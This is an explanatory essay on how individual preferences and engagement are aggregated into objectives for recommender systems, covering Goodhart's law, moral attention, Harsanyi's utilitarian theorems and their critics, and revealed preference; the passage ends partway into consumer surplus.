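# Aggregating individual preferences and attention into objectives for technology systems

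## How many people's choices become one number

Aggregation means combining facts about many people into one judgement or number, most simply by adding. Governments aggregate when they count votes or total the costs and benefits of a new bridge. Technology companies do it constantly. A company with a video feed, for example, records what millions of people click, watch and rate, reduces this to a figure such as total minutes watched, and keeps whichever version of the feed makes the figure larger. Philosophers have long disputed whether such a sum represents what is good for the people it counts, and so have economists in welfare economics, the branch that judges how well off a society is. The dispute now matters in practice because engineers have to give a feed, a search engine or an AI assistant something definite to maximise.

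The objective is the single number that engineers build or train a system to make as large as possible. A person picking a film for a friend can rely on tact and a rough idea of a good evening. A recommender system, the software that selects and orders items for each user of a platform, may choose from billions of items, and nobody checks its picks before they appear. Somebody therefore has to write down beforehand what makes one pick better than another. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that banning bad material doesn't remove this need. For example, a rule against false news doesn't determine which of the remaining stories should come first.

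### What a feed adds up

Stray and colleagues describe a process that many modern recommenders use. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, crude filter then cuts the pool to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates for a given user. A model scores each candidate, typically by estimating how likely the user is to click, share, comment or keep watching, and combining those probabilities using weights that the designers choose. The score may also include other signals, such as the credibility of the source. The highest-scoring items go to the top, often after a final step to vary the topics.

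The ranking depends heavily on the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that a like is worth 1 point and a comment 5. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a comment scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 10% chance of a comment scores 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, so it ranks higher, even if most of the comments are complaints.

Designers first relied on ratings. GroupLens, a mid-1990s system for filtering the Usenet discussion forum, asked readers to rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix's early recommenders used star ratings. According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, people were reluctant to rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to clicks and purchases. Behavioural data is also plentiful and avoids the ambiguity of rating scales. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes platforms converging on dwell time (how long a user lingers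 on an item), completion rates, shares and comments as their main evidence of what people prefer. These measures are usually called engagement. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) reports that optimising for engagement remains standard practice, despite research finding that it can significantly lower users' utility.

So far the adding has gone on inside one user's score. Adding across people happens when a company decides which scoring formula to keep. In an A/B test it gives different versions of a feed to different groups of users and compares their totals or averages. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, puts the extreme case in a formula. Its "engagement learner" is a platform whose payoff is

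U = Σ |r(u, i)|, summed over every user u and every item i,

where r(u, i) is the rating that the platform infers from user u's behaviour towards item i. Real comparisons have the same shape. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, measures what the company's recommender is worth by comparing platform-wide engagement under the deployed algorithm with engagement under plausible alternatives. The study is open about the gap this leaves: higher retention of subscribers should reflect greater consumer welfare, it notes, but its model covers only what people choose.

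### From behaviour to welfare to a sum

Anyone who treats total engagement as a measure of human good has made several inferences on the way, and each can fail by itself.

Systems have to infer people's preferences, their rankings of one option over another, from their behaviour. Economists call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) observes that the standard way of evaluating recommenders goes further and treats behaviour as the "ground truth" for satisfaction. But people act for many reasons. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) gives the examples of users who reply to a post out of anger, click only to find out what an item is, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. The computer scientist Kristina Lerman suspects that behavioural data is systematically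 skewed towards fast, automatic reactions. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that these reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so a model that learns to predict behaviour will mostly learn them. What people do today also trains the algorithm that determines what they see tomorrow, so the platform itself produces some of the preference that their behaviour seems to reveal.

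Then preference has to stand for welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. Someone can sincerely prefer an option and be worse off with it. Stray and colleagues list the familiar causes: a person may be uninformed, coerced or addicted, or may have learned to expect little. The word "utility" makes the difference between preference and welfare easy to miss because it has two senses. In the thin sense, utility is a number that represents a ranking. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2, 1 represent that ranking, and so do 1000, 2, 1. In the stronger sense, utility measures how well off someone is, so the size of the gaps between the numbers matters. Adding utilities requires this stronger sense, which a ranking alone doesn't supply.

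A measure that works well for each person may still not allow comparisons between people. Saying that an option helps one user more than it hurts another requires such a comparison, and minutes are a poor unit for it. Stray and colleagues point out that if older people read more slowly than younger people, a metric based on dwell time will overstate how satisfied the older readers are.

The last step is to choose a social welfare function, a rule that combines every individual's utility or ranking into one ranking for the group. The simplest one adds up everyone's utilities, while another might give extra weight to whoever is worst off. A plain sum hides how gains and losses are distributed. The total can rise when one person gains a lot and many people each lose a little, and it doesn't show who lost. Choosing to add also leaves open whose figures to include. A total of minutes spent on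 a platform leaves out people who never use it, though it may affect them.

### Three users, two feeds

An invented example shows several of these errors together. A company tries two feeds on the same three people and, unusually, also asks them to rate each feed out of 10.

| User | Minutes, feed X | Minutes, feed Y | Rating of X | Rating of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 50 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 45 | 3 | 7 |
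| C | 10 | 45 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 150 | 140 | 9 | 19 |

All three people rate Y higher than X, but X has more total minutes, 150 to 140. X also has the higher average, 50 minutes to about 47, because both totals are divided by three.

User A supplies 80% of the minutes on X. Switching to Y cuts A's viewing by 70 minutes and adds 25 for B and 35 for C. Because that is a net loss of 10 minutes, the company ships X, the feed nobody prefers. A's minutes are a poor measure of what A prefers, since A watches less than half as much under Y but likes it slightly better. They also outweigh everyone else's. Correcting only the second problem is enough to reverse the result, and it requires no ratings. If the company counts no more than 60 minutes per person, X scores 90 and Y scores 140. If it counts how many people watch more under each feed, Y wins two to one.

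Ratings, like minutes, may not be comparable between people, since one person's 7 may be another's 5. That doesn't matter here because all three users prefer Y on their own scales, so nobody has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Suppose instead that A loves X and gives it 9. The rating totals still favour Y, 19 to 14, but A now loses 4 points under Y while B and C gain 9 between them. Y is better only if the points are roughly comparable. If each of A's points represents more than 2.25 times as much welfare as a point of B's or C's, X is better. Most real decisions have winners and losers like this, and the ratings alone can't determine how much welfare one person's points represent relative to another's.

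### Goodhart's law

Minutes in the example are a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what one cares about. The faults described so far are present as soon as the company starts counting minutes, but another develops once it starts optimising for them. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a pattern found in past data usually breaks down when somebody uses it "for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes Goodhart's original remark in its account of how optimisation amplifies a badly specified goal.

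Clickbait is the standard example of how clicks can misrepresent what readers value. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as a sign that the reader valued the story. Clicks do signal interest, but clickbait, as Partnership on AI puts it, "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks". When clicks determine which stories get seen, publishers have an incentive to exploit that difference.

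*Embedded Agency* adopts an existing classification of four ways a proxy can diverge from its goal. In the regressional kind, proxy and goal correlate imperfectly, so the items with the best proxy scores owe part of their lead to luck or noise. In the extremal kind, a correlation that holds across ordinary items breaks down at the extreme values a powerful optimiser selects. In the causal kind, the proxy does not cause the goal, so raising one need not advance the other. For example, satisfied viewers may stay longer, but making a feed harder to leave does not satisfy them. In the adversarial kind, other people learn the rule and game it. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* models a group of users who coordinate to overrate items. A platform whose payoff is total engagement gains more from their inflated ratings than from honest ones, because the inflation counts toward the total.

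*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimising a measure M on the goal G depends on the tail of the discrepancy between them, that is, on how common very large gaps are. Optimisation here means keeping only the options whose measure exceeds a threshold m, then raising m and tracking E[G | M > m], the average value of the goal among the options that remain. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, further optimisation is useless for the goal, and in the strong form it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign case, in which optimisation stays useful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that this case arises when extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme discrepancies. In a video feed ranked by watch time, for example, picking from the top works if superb videos are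 more common than extremely compulsive ones. If the compulsive ones are more common, they fill the top of the ranking, and optimising harder brings in more of them.

A flawed proxy can therefore still be worth using in moderation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, however little information a system has about the true goal, some proxy improves on the status quo, provided the system's capabilities are constrained tightly enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. In the same model, without that constraint, a sufficiently capable system optimising an imperfect proxy causes catastrophe. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but it does not establish that minutes watched is such a proxy.

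### Two senses of attention

Minutes watched are often described as attention, a word with two meanings that are easily confused. One comes from economics, where attention is a scarce resource that companies compete for and that can be counted in minutes or views. Herbert Simon wrote in a 1971 essay that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", a line that Conversable Economist's *economics of information overload thoughts from herb simon* (2015) traces to its source.

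The other meaning of attention comes from moral philosophy. For the French philosopher Simone Weil (1909–1943), attention meant suspending one's own projects and assumptions in order to take in another person as that person is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simone Weil* stresses that she did not assess it by its consequences. The British philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch borrowed the idea and described "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". In her best-known example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, a mother-in-law privately thinks her son's wife vulgar and juvenile but behaves impeccably towards her. She suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, looks again, and comes to see the younger woman as refreshingly simple and youthful. Her conduct never changes, so even a complete log of her behaviour would not record what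 Murdoch considers a moral achievement.

Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, make a similar point with a babysitter who stares at a phone all evening while the child goes quietly to bed. The outcome is the same as with a watchful sitter, but the babysitter was still negligent. They also connect the two meanings of attention, because recommenders steer the same scarce attention that people need to notice a friend's depression or a stranger's need. Marin (2024), in *Attending to the Online Other*, argues that the constant bidding for users' attention on social media makes it harder for them to perceive one another as moral agents. Below, "engagement" means the quantity that platforms count, and "moral attention" means patient, accurate regard for a particular person. For example, two hours spent on a feed full of friends' posts is a lot of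 engagement but may include no moral attention.

### Five positions and four questions

Ethics and welfare economics offer several accounts of what should replace total minutes, or justify using them. Utilitarians hold that the better outcome has the greater sum of everyone's welfare, and can cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that derives a sum from assumptions about rational choice. A second camp, closer to everyday economics, would add up what people choose or would pay for, because they think outsiders are poor judges of other people's good. Critics of unrestricted adding reply that some losses to one person are so grave that no number of small benefits to others can outweigh them. Care ethicists and defenders of partiality (giving extra weight to people with whom one has a particular relationship) start from the needs of those who depend on one another, and doubt that a total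 over strangers captures what people owe them. Others judge a system by what it leaves people free to do and be, and by the values they would endorse on reflection.

These camps disagree on four questions. The first, which matters most to those who want to add up choices, is whether time spent shows what is good for users. The second is whether a total of individual valuations leaves out something each user cares about, since a user may value a platform mainly because everyone else is on it. The third is whether any rule can fairly combine people's rankings when they conflict, unlike those of users A, B and C, who all preferred Y. The fourth is whether a system that millions of people use can serve particular relationships, or whether its designers can at most avoid interfering with the people in them.

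## The case for adding up everyone's good

Utilitarians rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. This appeals to people partly because it treats everyone equally, since a gain to a stranger adds as much to the sum as the same gain to a friend or a king. It also takes into account how many people benefit. If a doctor has enough of a drug to cure either one patient or five others with the same illness, curing the five does more good because their gains add up to more than the one patient's.

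These ideas are also compatible with rules other than addition. Suppose Ann and Bob each have 5 units of welfare in one outcome, while in another Ann has 10 and Bob has 0. The totals match, so a utilitarian considers the outcomes equally good. A prioritarian, who thinks a unit of welfare matters more when it goes to someone with less, prefers the equal split. Prioritarians also give Ann and Bob the same standing, since swapping their names wouldn't change the verdict, and they too would cure the five. Defending the plain sum therefore requires a reason to reject the extra weight prioritarians give to people with less.

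The classical utilitarians barely argued for adding up everyone's good. Jeremy Bentham said to "sum up the numbers expressive of the degrees of good tendency" of an act for each person, but the philosopher Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham to justify summing specifically. John Stuart Mill wrote little more than that each person's happiness is good for that person, so everyone's happiness together is "a good to the aggregate of all persons". According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare also took summing for granted. In two papers, published in 1953 and 1955, John Harsanyi argued for summing from the theory of rational choice under risk.

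### Utility from gambles

A ranking of options doesn't show how large the gaps between them are, but choices involving gambles can. Suppose someone likes bananas best, coconuts least and strawberries somewhere in between. Let a banana have a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. The person then chooses between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that gives a banana with probability p and a coconut otherwise. The strawberry's utility is the value of p at which the person is indifferent. If they would give up the strawberry only for at least a 90% chance of the banana, the strawberry's utility is 0.9, which means they like strawberries nearly as much as bananas.

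John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that utility can be measured on a numerical scale for anyone whose ranking of prospects (outcomes with probabilities attached) obeys a few axioms. The person must be able to compare any two prospects, and the rankings must not form a cycle. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be better than B, and another must be worse than B. Under the independence axiom, if A is better than B, mixing the same chance of some further prospect into both does not reverse the order. Given these axioms, the utility of a gamble is its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are not. Below, "utility" means this number. Whether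 it also measures welfare is disputed.

### The Aggregation Theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem concerns a fixed group of people and has three conditions:

- **Individual rationality.** For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms.
- **Social rationality.** The moral ranking of prospects, by how good they are overall, obeys the same axioms.
- **Pareto.** If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall.

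Harsanyi stated the conditions in terms of what people prefer, while Greaves and others restate them in terms of what is good for people. The two versions agree if getting what one prefers is what makes a life go well.

The conclusion is that a weighted sum represents the moral ranking:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + ... + aₙuₙ + b

Here uᵢ is person i's utility, aᵢ is that person's weight, and b is a constant that doesn't affect any comparison. Bench-Capon (2018) quotes Harsanyi's explanation that aᵢ is the value W takes when person i's utility is 1 and everyone else's is 0. Karni and Weymark (2024) note that with the strong form of Pareto given above, the weights can all be positive.

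Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the result using an example in which two people receive fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6, and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.5. On the moral scale, giving both people bananas scores 1 and giving both coconuts scores 0. The problem is to find x, the moral score of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

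1. Consider two ways of using a coin. In the joint toss, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, while tails gives them both coconuts. In the split toss, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Either way, Ann has a 50% chance of her apple and Bob a 50% chance of his strawberry. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by Pareto they are equally good overall.
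2. Let w be the moral score of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. For Ann, an apple is exactly as good as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. Bob gets his coconut regardless, so by Pareto the apple and the gamble are also equally good overall. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob therefore scores 0.6w. Likewise, if a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann scores v, then a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann scores 0.5v.
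3. The moral ranking obeys the axioms, so a toss scores the average of its two results. The joint toss scores ½x + ½(0), and the split toss scores ½(0.6w) + ½(0.5v). Since the tosses are equally good, x = 0.6w + 0.5v.

Here x is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities, with weights w and v. If both weights are 0.5, x is 0.55. The addition comes from probability theory, where the value of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. The Pareto principle extends this addition from the chances one person faces to the goods several people receive.

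The proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can be paired with any fruit for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Harsanyi did not state this assumption until 1992, after the philosopher Michael Resnik had pointed it out. The theorem still holds without it, although the algebra is harder and more than one set of weights may fit.

### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem, from the 1953 paper, starts with a thought experiment in which you choose between two societies without knowing who you will be. You have an equal chance of being each member of the society you choose, and you would take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances, so you could not judge a monk's life by how much you enjoy parties. Harsanyi held that moral judgements are the preferences a rational and sympathetic person would have in this position.

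If the observer obeys the axioms, adding up utilities follows directly. Suppose that in one society Ann's life has a utility of 8 to the observer and Bob's has 2, while in the other both lives have 4. The first society is worth ½(8) + ½(2) = 5 and the second is worth 4, so the observer chooses the first. With n people, the observer maximises the average of n utilities. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes a passage in which Harsanyi derives this "arithmetical mean" without any additional ethical postulate. For a population of fixed size, the average and the sum always rank societies in the same order.

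John Rawls later made a similar device famous as the veil of ignorance, but drew the opposite conclusion. He did not allow the people behind the veil to use probabilities, and argued that they would choose the society whose worst position is best. In the example, they would choose 4 and 4. Greaves describes Rawls's rule as highly non-standard decision theory. It does seem extreme as a rule for gambling, because someone who followed it would refuse any chance of a large gain if it came with the slightest risk of a small loss.

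### Weights and units

Equal chances of being Ann or Bob guarantee them equal weights only once the observer has put their lives on a single scale, and the axioms don't determine how to do that. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that Ann's influence on the result depends on how far apart the observer places being Ann with a banana and being Ann with a coconut, and two sympathetic observers could disagree about that distance.

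The same gap is easier to see in the Aggregation Theorem. Suppose a policy raises Ann's utility by 3 and lowers Bob's by 2. With weights of 1 each, the sum rises by 1. But the unit of Bob's scale is arbitrary, so we can halve it, which turns his loss of 2 into a loss of 4. With the same weights, the sum now falls by 1, even though Bob's preferences haven't changed. "Give everyone a weight of 1" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies how many of Bob's units equal one of Ann's.

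Gustafsson and Kowalczyk close the gap with a principle of impartiality, which says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Added to Harsanyi's theorem, it puts everyone's utility on the same scale and eliminates the weights. But the principle makes sense only if different people's levels of welfare can be compared. Greaves accepts that without some such addition, Harsanyi established at most weighted utilitarianism, in which some people may count for more than others.

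The economist Amartya Sen also objected to how Harsanyi's theorem treats the weights. The theorem takes one set of individual preferences as given, so the weights can change when the preferences do. Sen thought a real argument for utilitarianism should hold the weights constant whatever people want. In response, Mongin (1994) set out to prove a version of the theorem that covers many possible sets of preferences at once.

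### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Some economists doubt that anyone can measure two people's satisfaction on the same scale. In 1932 Lionel Robbins, the best known of them, argued that no observation can test whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, because each of us can look only into our own mind. We can watch what Ann and Bob choose, but their choices would be the same if Bob felt everything ten times as strongly.

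Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, begins with an everyday example of comparing how much different people would benefit from something. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert wonders which friend would enjoy it most, and usually arrives at an answer. Utilitarians need only this kind of comparison, between the amounts people gain or lose. If a change affects only Ann and Bob, it increases the sum when she gains more than he loses, regardless of who was better off to begin with. Rawls's rule instead requires comparing people's levels of well-being, because it has to identify who is worst off.

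Harsanyi then explains how such comparisons could be more than guesswork. People get different satisfaction from the same concert because they differ in upbringing, experience and genes. If psychological laws link those causes to satisfaction, the same laws apply to everyone, so one can estimate what a person with Ann's history would get from Ann's situation. Harsanyi admits that we know little about these laws and will make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but argues that the judgements are still meaningful, since a meaningless judgement could not be mistaken. He also concedes that when devotees of some esoteric abstract art report great enjoyment, an outsider who doesn't enjoy it may have no way to tell whether they are deceiving themselves.

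That answers the worry that we know too little about other minds, but it does less against Robbins's stronger point. The laws would have to yield amounts of satisfaction on a common scale, and he questioned whether any such scale exists. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng proposes a possible unit for such a scale, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. If one such step is worth the same in everybody, we can compare two people by counting steps. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that more sensitive people, who can tell finer shades of pleasure apart, would then gain more from the same rise in income. A utilitarian who adopts this unit therefore has a reason to give them the money.

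Harsanyi also had a reply that doesn't require a common psychological scale. A rational person who bets on uncertain events acts as if they had assigned probabilities to them, even when the evidence doesn't determine any. In the same way, anyone whose moral ranking meets the theorem's conditions acts as if they had compared people's utilities. The philosopher John Broome goes further and holds that the very meaning of quantities of people's good guarantees that they add up to the general good. On that view, to call Ann's gain larger than Bob's loss is just to judge the exchange an improvement. The total therefore can't differ from the general good, but nobody can use it to find out whether the exchange is an improvement. Nebel thinks Broome is wrong and leans towards the view that there is some independent way to compare people's good.

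### Does utility measure welfare?

Even if people can be compared, Harsanyi's theorem adds up utilities, which are numbers derived from attitudes to gambles, while a utilitarian wants to add up welfare. Sen and the economist John Weymark based the most influential criticism of Harsanyi on this difference. Sen wrote that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", only linearity.

Suppose, for example, that we can measure welfare directly and that each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. Such people are cautious, so they would rather have 5 units of welfare for certain (utility 2.24) than a coin toss between 10 and 0 (expected utility 1.58). We can now apply these utilities to the two outcomes for Ann and Bob, with weights of 1 each.

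| Welfare of Ann and Bob | Sum of welfare | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 4.47 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

The table's last column is double the utilities of the gamble and the sure thing. The sum of utilities is higher for the equal outcome, so this moral ranking meets all of Harsanyi's conditions and is prioritarian. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude more generally that the theorem links attitudes towards inequality with attitudes towards risk. If it is right to be cautious with one's own welfare, it is right to give priority to the worse off. The plain sum of welfare follows only if a person should be willing to play double or quits with their whole welfare at even odds. They report that Broome finds this implausible at first sight.

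In 1952, the economist Marcus Fleming proved a related theorem that doesn't involve gambles, and Harsanyi endorsed it. Its main condition is that when two outcomes differ only for two people, which outcome is better doesn't depend on how everyone else is doing. With at least three people and some technical assumptions, this implies that outcomes are morally ranked by the sum of individual utilities. But one unit of utility here means one unit of moral importance, so the theorem allows a sum of square roots of welfare just as it allows a sum of welfare.

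Weymark argued that the linear form of Harsanyi's formula has no ethical significance. The axioms concern only how people rank prospects, and many sets of numbers fit the same ranking. Economists choose the numbers that work with the expected utility formula because they are convenient. If those numbers are all positive, squaring them keeps every outcome in the same order, but the moral ranking is no longer a simple sum of them.

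Harsanyi never gave this objection much weight. He replied that if Sen agreed that policy should maximise a weighted sum of these utilities, then Sen was a utilitarian in all but name, and that refusing to call the utilities welfare was a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Later defenders took the objection more seriously.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, respond to Sen's complaint that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" by introducing one. They imagine a classical utilitarian who measures each person's welfare without reference to gambles and ranks riskless outcomes by the unweighted sum. They assume this utilitarian can extend the ranking to gambles while respecting Harsanyi's conditions. By the Aggregation Theorem, the extended ranking is given by a weighted sum of utilities. Adding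 welfare and adding weighted utilities therefore rank riskless outcomes the same way. If outcomes are varied enough, that can happen only when each person's utility rises linearly with their welfare. So anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions, utilitarian or not, ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

Much depends on the assumption about extending the ranking, which fails for the people whose utility is the square root of their welfare. The classical utilitarian calls (5, 5), (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally good, but no positive weights on the square roots reproduce those ties. The utilitarian must therefore either override what is better for each of these people under risk or break the axioms. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that no utilitarian they know of would reject the assumption. But Sen was not defending utilitarianism, and a critic who thinks it reasonable to be cautious with one's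 own welfare can treat the conflict as evidence against the plain sum. Fleurbaey and Mongin also acknowledge that their weights may be unequal, which they consider a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

Greaves questions whether there is a second quantity for Sen and Weymark to point to. A team moving cubic boxes of different sizes can tell which of two boxes is bigger, but whether one is twice as big as the other has no definite answer, because a cube with twice the side has four times the face area and eight times the volume. Greaves argues that "well-being" was similarly indefinite before decision theory, when people could say which life was better for someone but had never settled what "twice as much better" meant. Harsanyi picked one way of making it precise, as physicists did when relativity split the old notion of mass in two, and on that reading the utilitarian formula is true.

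Whether this rescues Harsanyi depends on whether welfare has a scale of its own. Sen thought it did, and that we know it by introspection. Health economists also ask how many years in poor health are worth one year in good health, which yields a scale if welfare adds up over a life. If nothing favours one of these scales over the rest, Greaves is right that the dispute is about a word. But then the utilitarian's victory is smaller too, because the ranking in the table above is utilitarian on the scale that comes from gambles and prioritarian on the scale the example started with. Under either name, we still have to decide how much inequality to accept for a larger total, and the theorem settles that only by tying it to how much risk a person should accept for a larger expected gain.

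### Fairness and the coin toss

Other critics reject the theorem's conditions. Egalitarians object to the Pareto condition, and their objection applies to the first step of the fruit proof. In the joint toss Ann and Bob do well or badly together, while in the split toss one of them always gets a coconut and the other a favourite fruit. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer the joint toss, but the Pareto condition rules out that preference because neither Ann nor Bob has any reason to care which toss takes place.

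In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond challenged social rationality instead. In his example, one indivisible good, say a kidney, could go to Ann or to Bob. Whoever receives it has a utility of 1, and the other has 0. *Fairness and Utilitarianism without Independence* (Ma and Safra, 2016) gives the example in these numbers.

| Choice | Ann | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | 1 | 0 | 1 |
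| Give it to Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Diamond thought tossing a coin for the kidney was clearly better than giving it to Ann, since the toss gives Bob a fair chance. Under Harsanyi's conditions, it can't be better. If the two outcomes are equally good, then by the independence axiom any mixture of them is exactly as good as either. Adjusting the weights doesn't help, because the toss scores the average of the other two options, which can't be higher than both. Ma and Safra conclude that principles for social decisions should come from a society's norms rather than from what is rational for one person.

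Harsanyi (1978) would not give up the axiom, and calls the principles behind expected utility "absolutely compelling rationality requirements for serious policy decisions". On this view, breaking them is harder to excuse when the stakes are higher.

One argument for holding firm is that an official who thinks tossing a coin is better than giving the kidney to Ann would never hand it over. If the coin comes up for Ann, the official can give her the kidney or toss again, and by their own ranking tossing again is better. Diamond's supporters can answer that Bob has had his chance and that a second toss would cheat Ann. This is sensible, but it makes the history of a decision part of what is good about its result.

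Defenders of the theorem can use the same idea. If Bob resents being passed over without a chance, his resentment belongs in the description of the outcome. Suppose it lowers his utility from 0 to −0.2 when the kidney goes straight to Ann, and Ann would feel the same in his place. Giving the kidney directly to either of them then yields a total of 0.8, while the toss still yields 1, so the theorem ranks the toss higher. This reply works whenever unfairness hurts somebody, but not for anyone who thinks Bob has a complaint even if he never learns how the official decided.

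### Utility legions

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, points out that if one accepts all the conditions and treats people alike, the chance to help a large enough group outweighs every other consideration. He coined the term "utility legion" for such a group. It is a counterpart to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a single being who gets so much out of resources that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else to it.

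The argument uses only gambles and the Pareto principle. Suppose that sparing one stranger a bout of malaria is worth giving Dana a mild headache. Dana would rather run a one-in-a-million risk of losing a leg than have the headache for certain, so sparing the stranger is worth that risk too. If a million strangers would otherwise get malaria, sparing one at random gives each a one-in-a-million chance of escaping it, and so does a one-in-a-million chance of sparing them all. These two options are equally good for every stranger, so they are equally good overall. A one-in-a-million chance that all the strangers escape malaria and Dana loses a leg is therefore better than leaving things as they are. By the independence axiom, this is still true when the chance becomes a certainty, so sparing a million strangers is worth Dana's leg.

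Many people would accept that exchange. But the same reasoning justifies any harm to Dana if the crowd is large enough, even if the benefit to each stranger is as small as one fewer headache, because a million equal benefits are worth exactly a million times as much as one. Karnofsky's real candidates for legions are the global poor, animals on factory farms and people who may live in the far future. They are unlikely to return the favour, and obligations to them could crowd out causes closer to home. He accepts this as a guide to giving money and choosing a career. If he finds that he values the millionth benefit less than the first, he attributes that to his own preferences, not to the interests of the people he could help. He doesn't apply the rule to everything, and would keep a promise without first adding up the benefits and harms.

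Nebel objects that the argument for monsters and legions needs more than Harsanyi's premises, for instance that utilities have no upper limit. A monster does need that, since one person can't outweigh everyone else if their utility is capped at a modest level. A legion doesn't, but it needs weights that don't shrink too quickly as people are added. Harsanyi's original theorem would allow weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which never add up to more than 2 however many people there are. A utilitarian who treats everyone alike can't use such unequal weights to avoid the conclusion about legions.

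Critics are more confident that no number of cured headaches could justify taking Dana's life than they are in Pareto for gambles or the independence axiom, so they reject one of the premises. Many also object that Dana bears her whole loss alone, while no single person receives all million benefits. This objection is known as the separateness of persons.

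## The case for adding up what people choose

Robbins's claim that no observation can compare two people's satisfaction made it hard for economists to advise governments on tariffs, dams and railways, since nearly all of these help some people and hurt others. From the 1930s onwards, many economists tried to give that advice using only what people choose and what they would pay. Official cost-benefit analysis grew out of their methods, and designers of recommender systems rely on similar reasoning, usually without stating it.

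### Choices instead of happiness

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer behaviour on observed purchases alone. If a shopper buys basket A when basket B would have cost no more, the shopper has revealed a preference for A over B. A consistent shopper will then never buy B when A is affordable.

Suppose basket A contains 4 loaves and 3 cheeses, while basket B contains 6 loaves and 1 cheese. One week a loaf costs 1 and a cheese costs 2, so A costs 10 and B costs 8. A shopper who buys A could have had B for less, and so prefers A. The next week the prices swap, so A costs 11 and B costs 13. If the shopper now buys B, the two purchases contradict each other, unless the shopper's tastes have changed. An economist can check for such contradictions without asking anyone how they feel.

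Purchases that pass the check give only a ranking of each shopper's options, which is utility in the thin sense. That ranking can't be used to weigh one shopper's gain against another's loss.

The Pareto condition in Harsanyi's theorem avoids that problem. A change is a Pareto improvement if somebody prefers it and nobody objects to it, like the earlier switch from feed X to feed Y. A situation is Pareto efficient when no Pareto improvement is possible.

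Few people object to Pareto improvements, but most real policies don't qualify because they make at least one person worse off. Breaking up a monopoly, for example, harms its owner. An efficient outcome can also be extremely unequal. If Ann and Bob have 100 to divide, any split that uses the whole sum is efficient, including one that gives Ann everything, because Bob can gain only if Ann loses.

### What people would pay

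To go further, economists needed to know how much people want things as well as which things they prefer. In 1844 the French engineer Jules Dupuit suggested measuring the usefulness of a bridge by the most people would pay to cross it. Alfred Marshall later made a version of this idea, called consumer surplus, standard in economics. It is the difference between the most a buyer would pay for something and what they actually pay.

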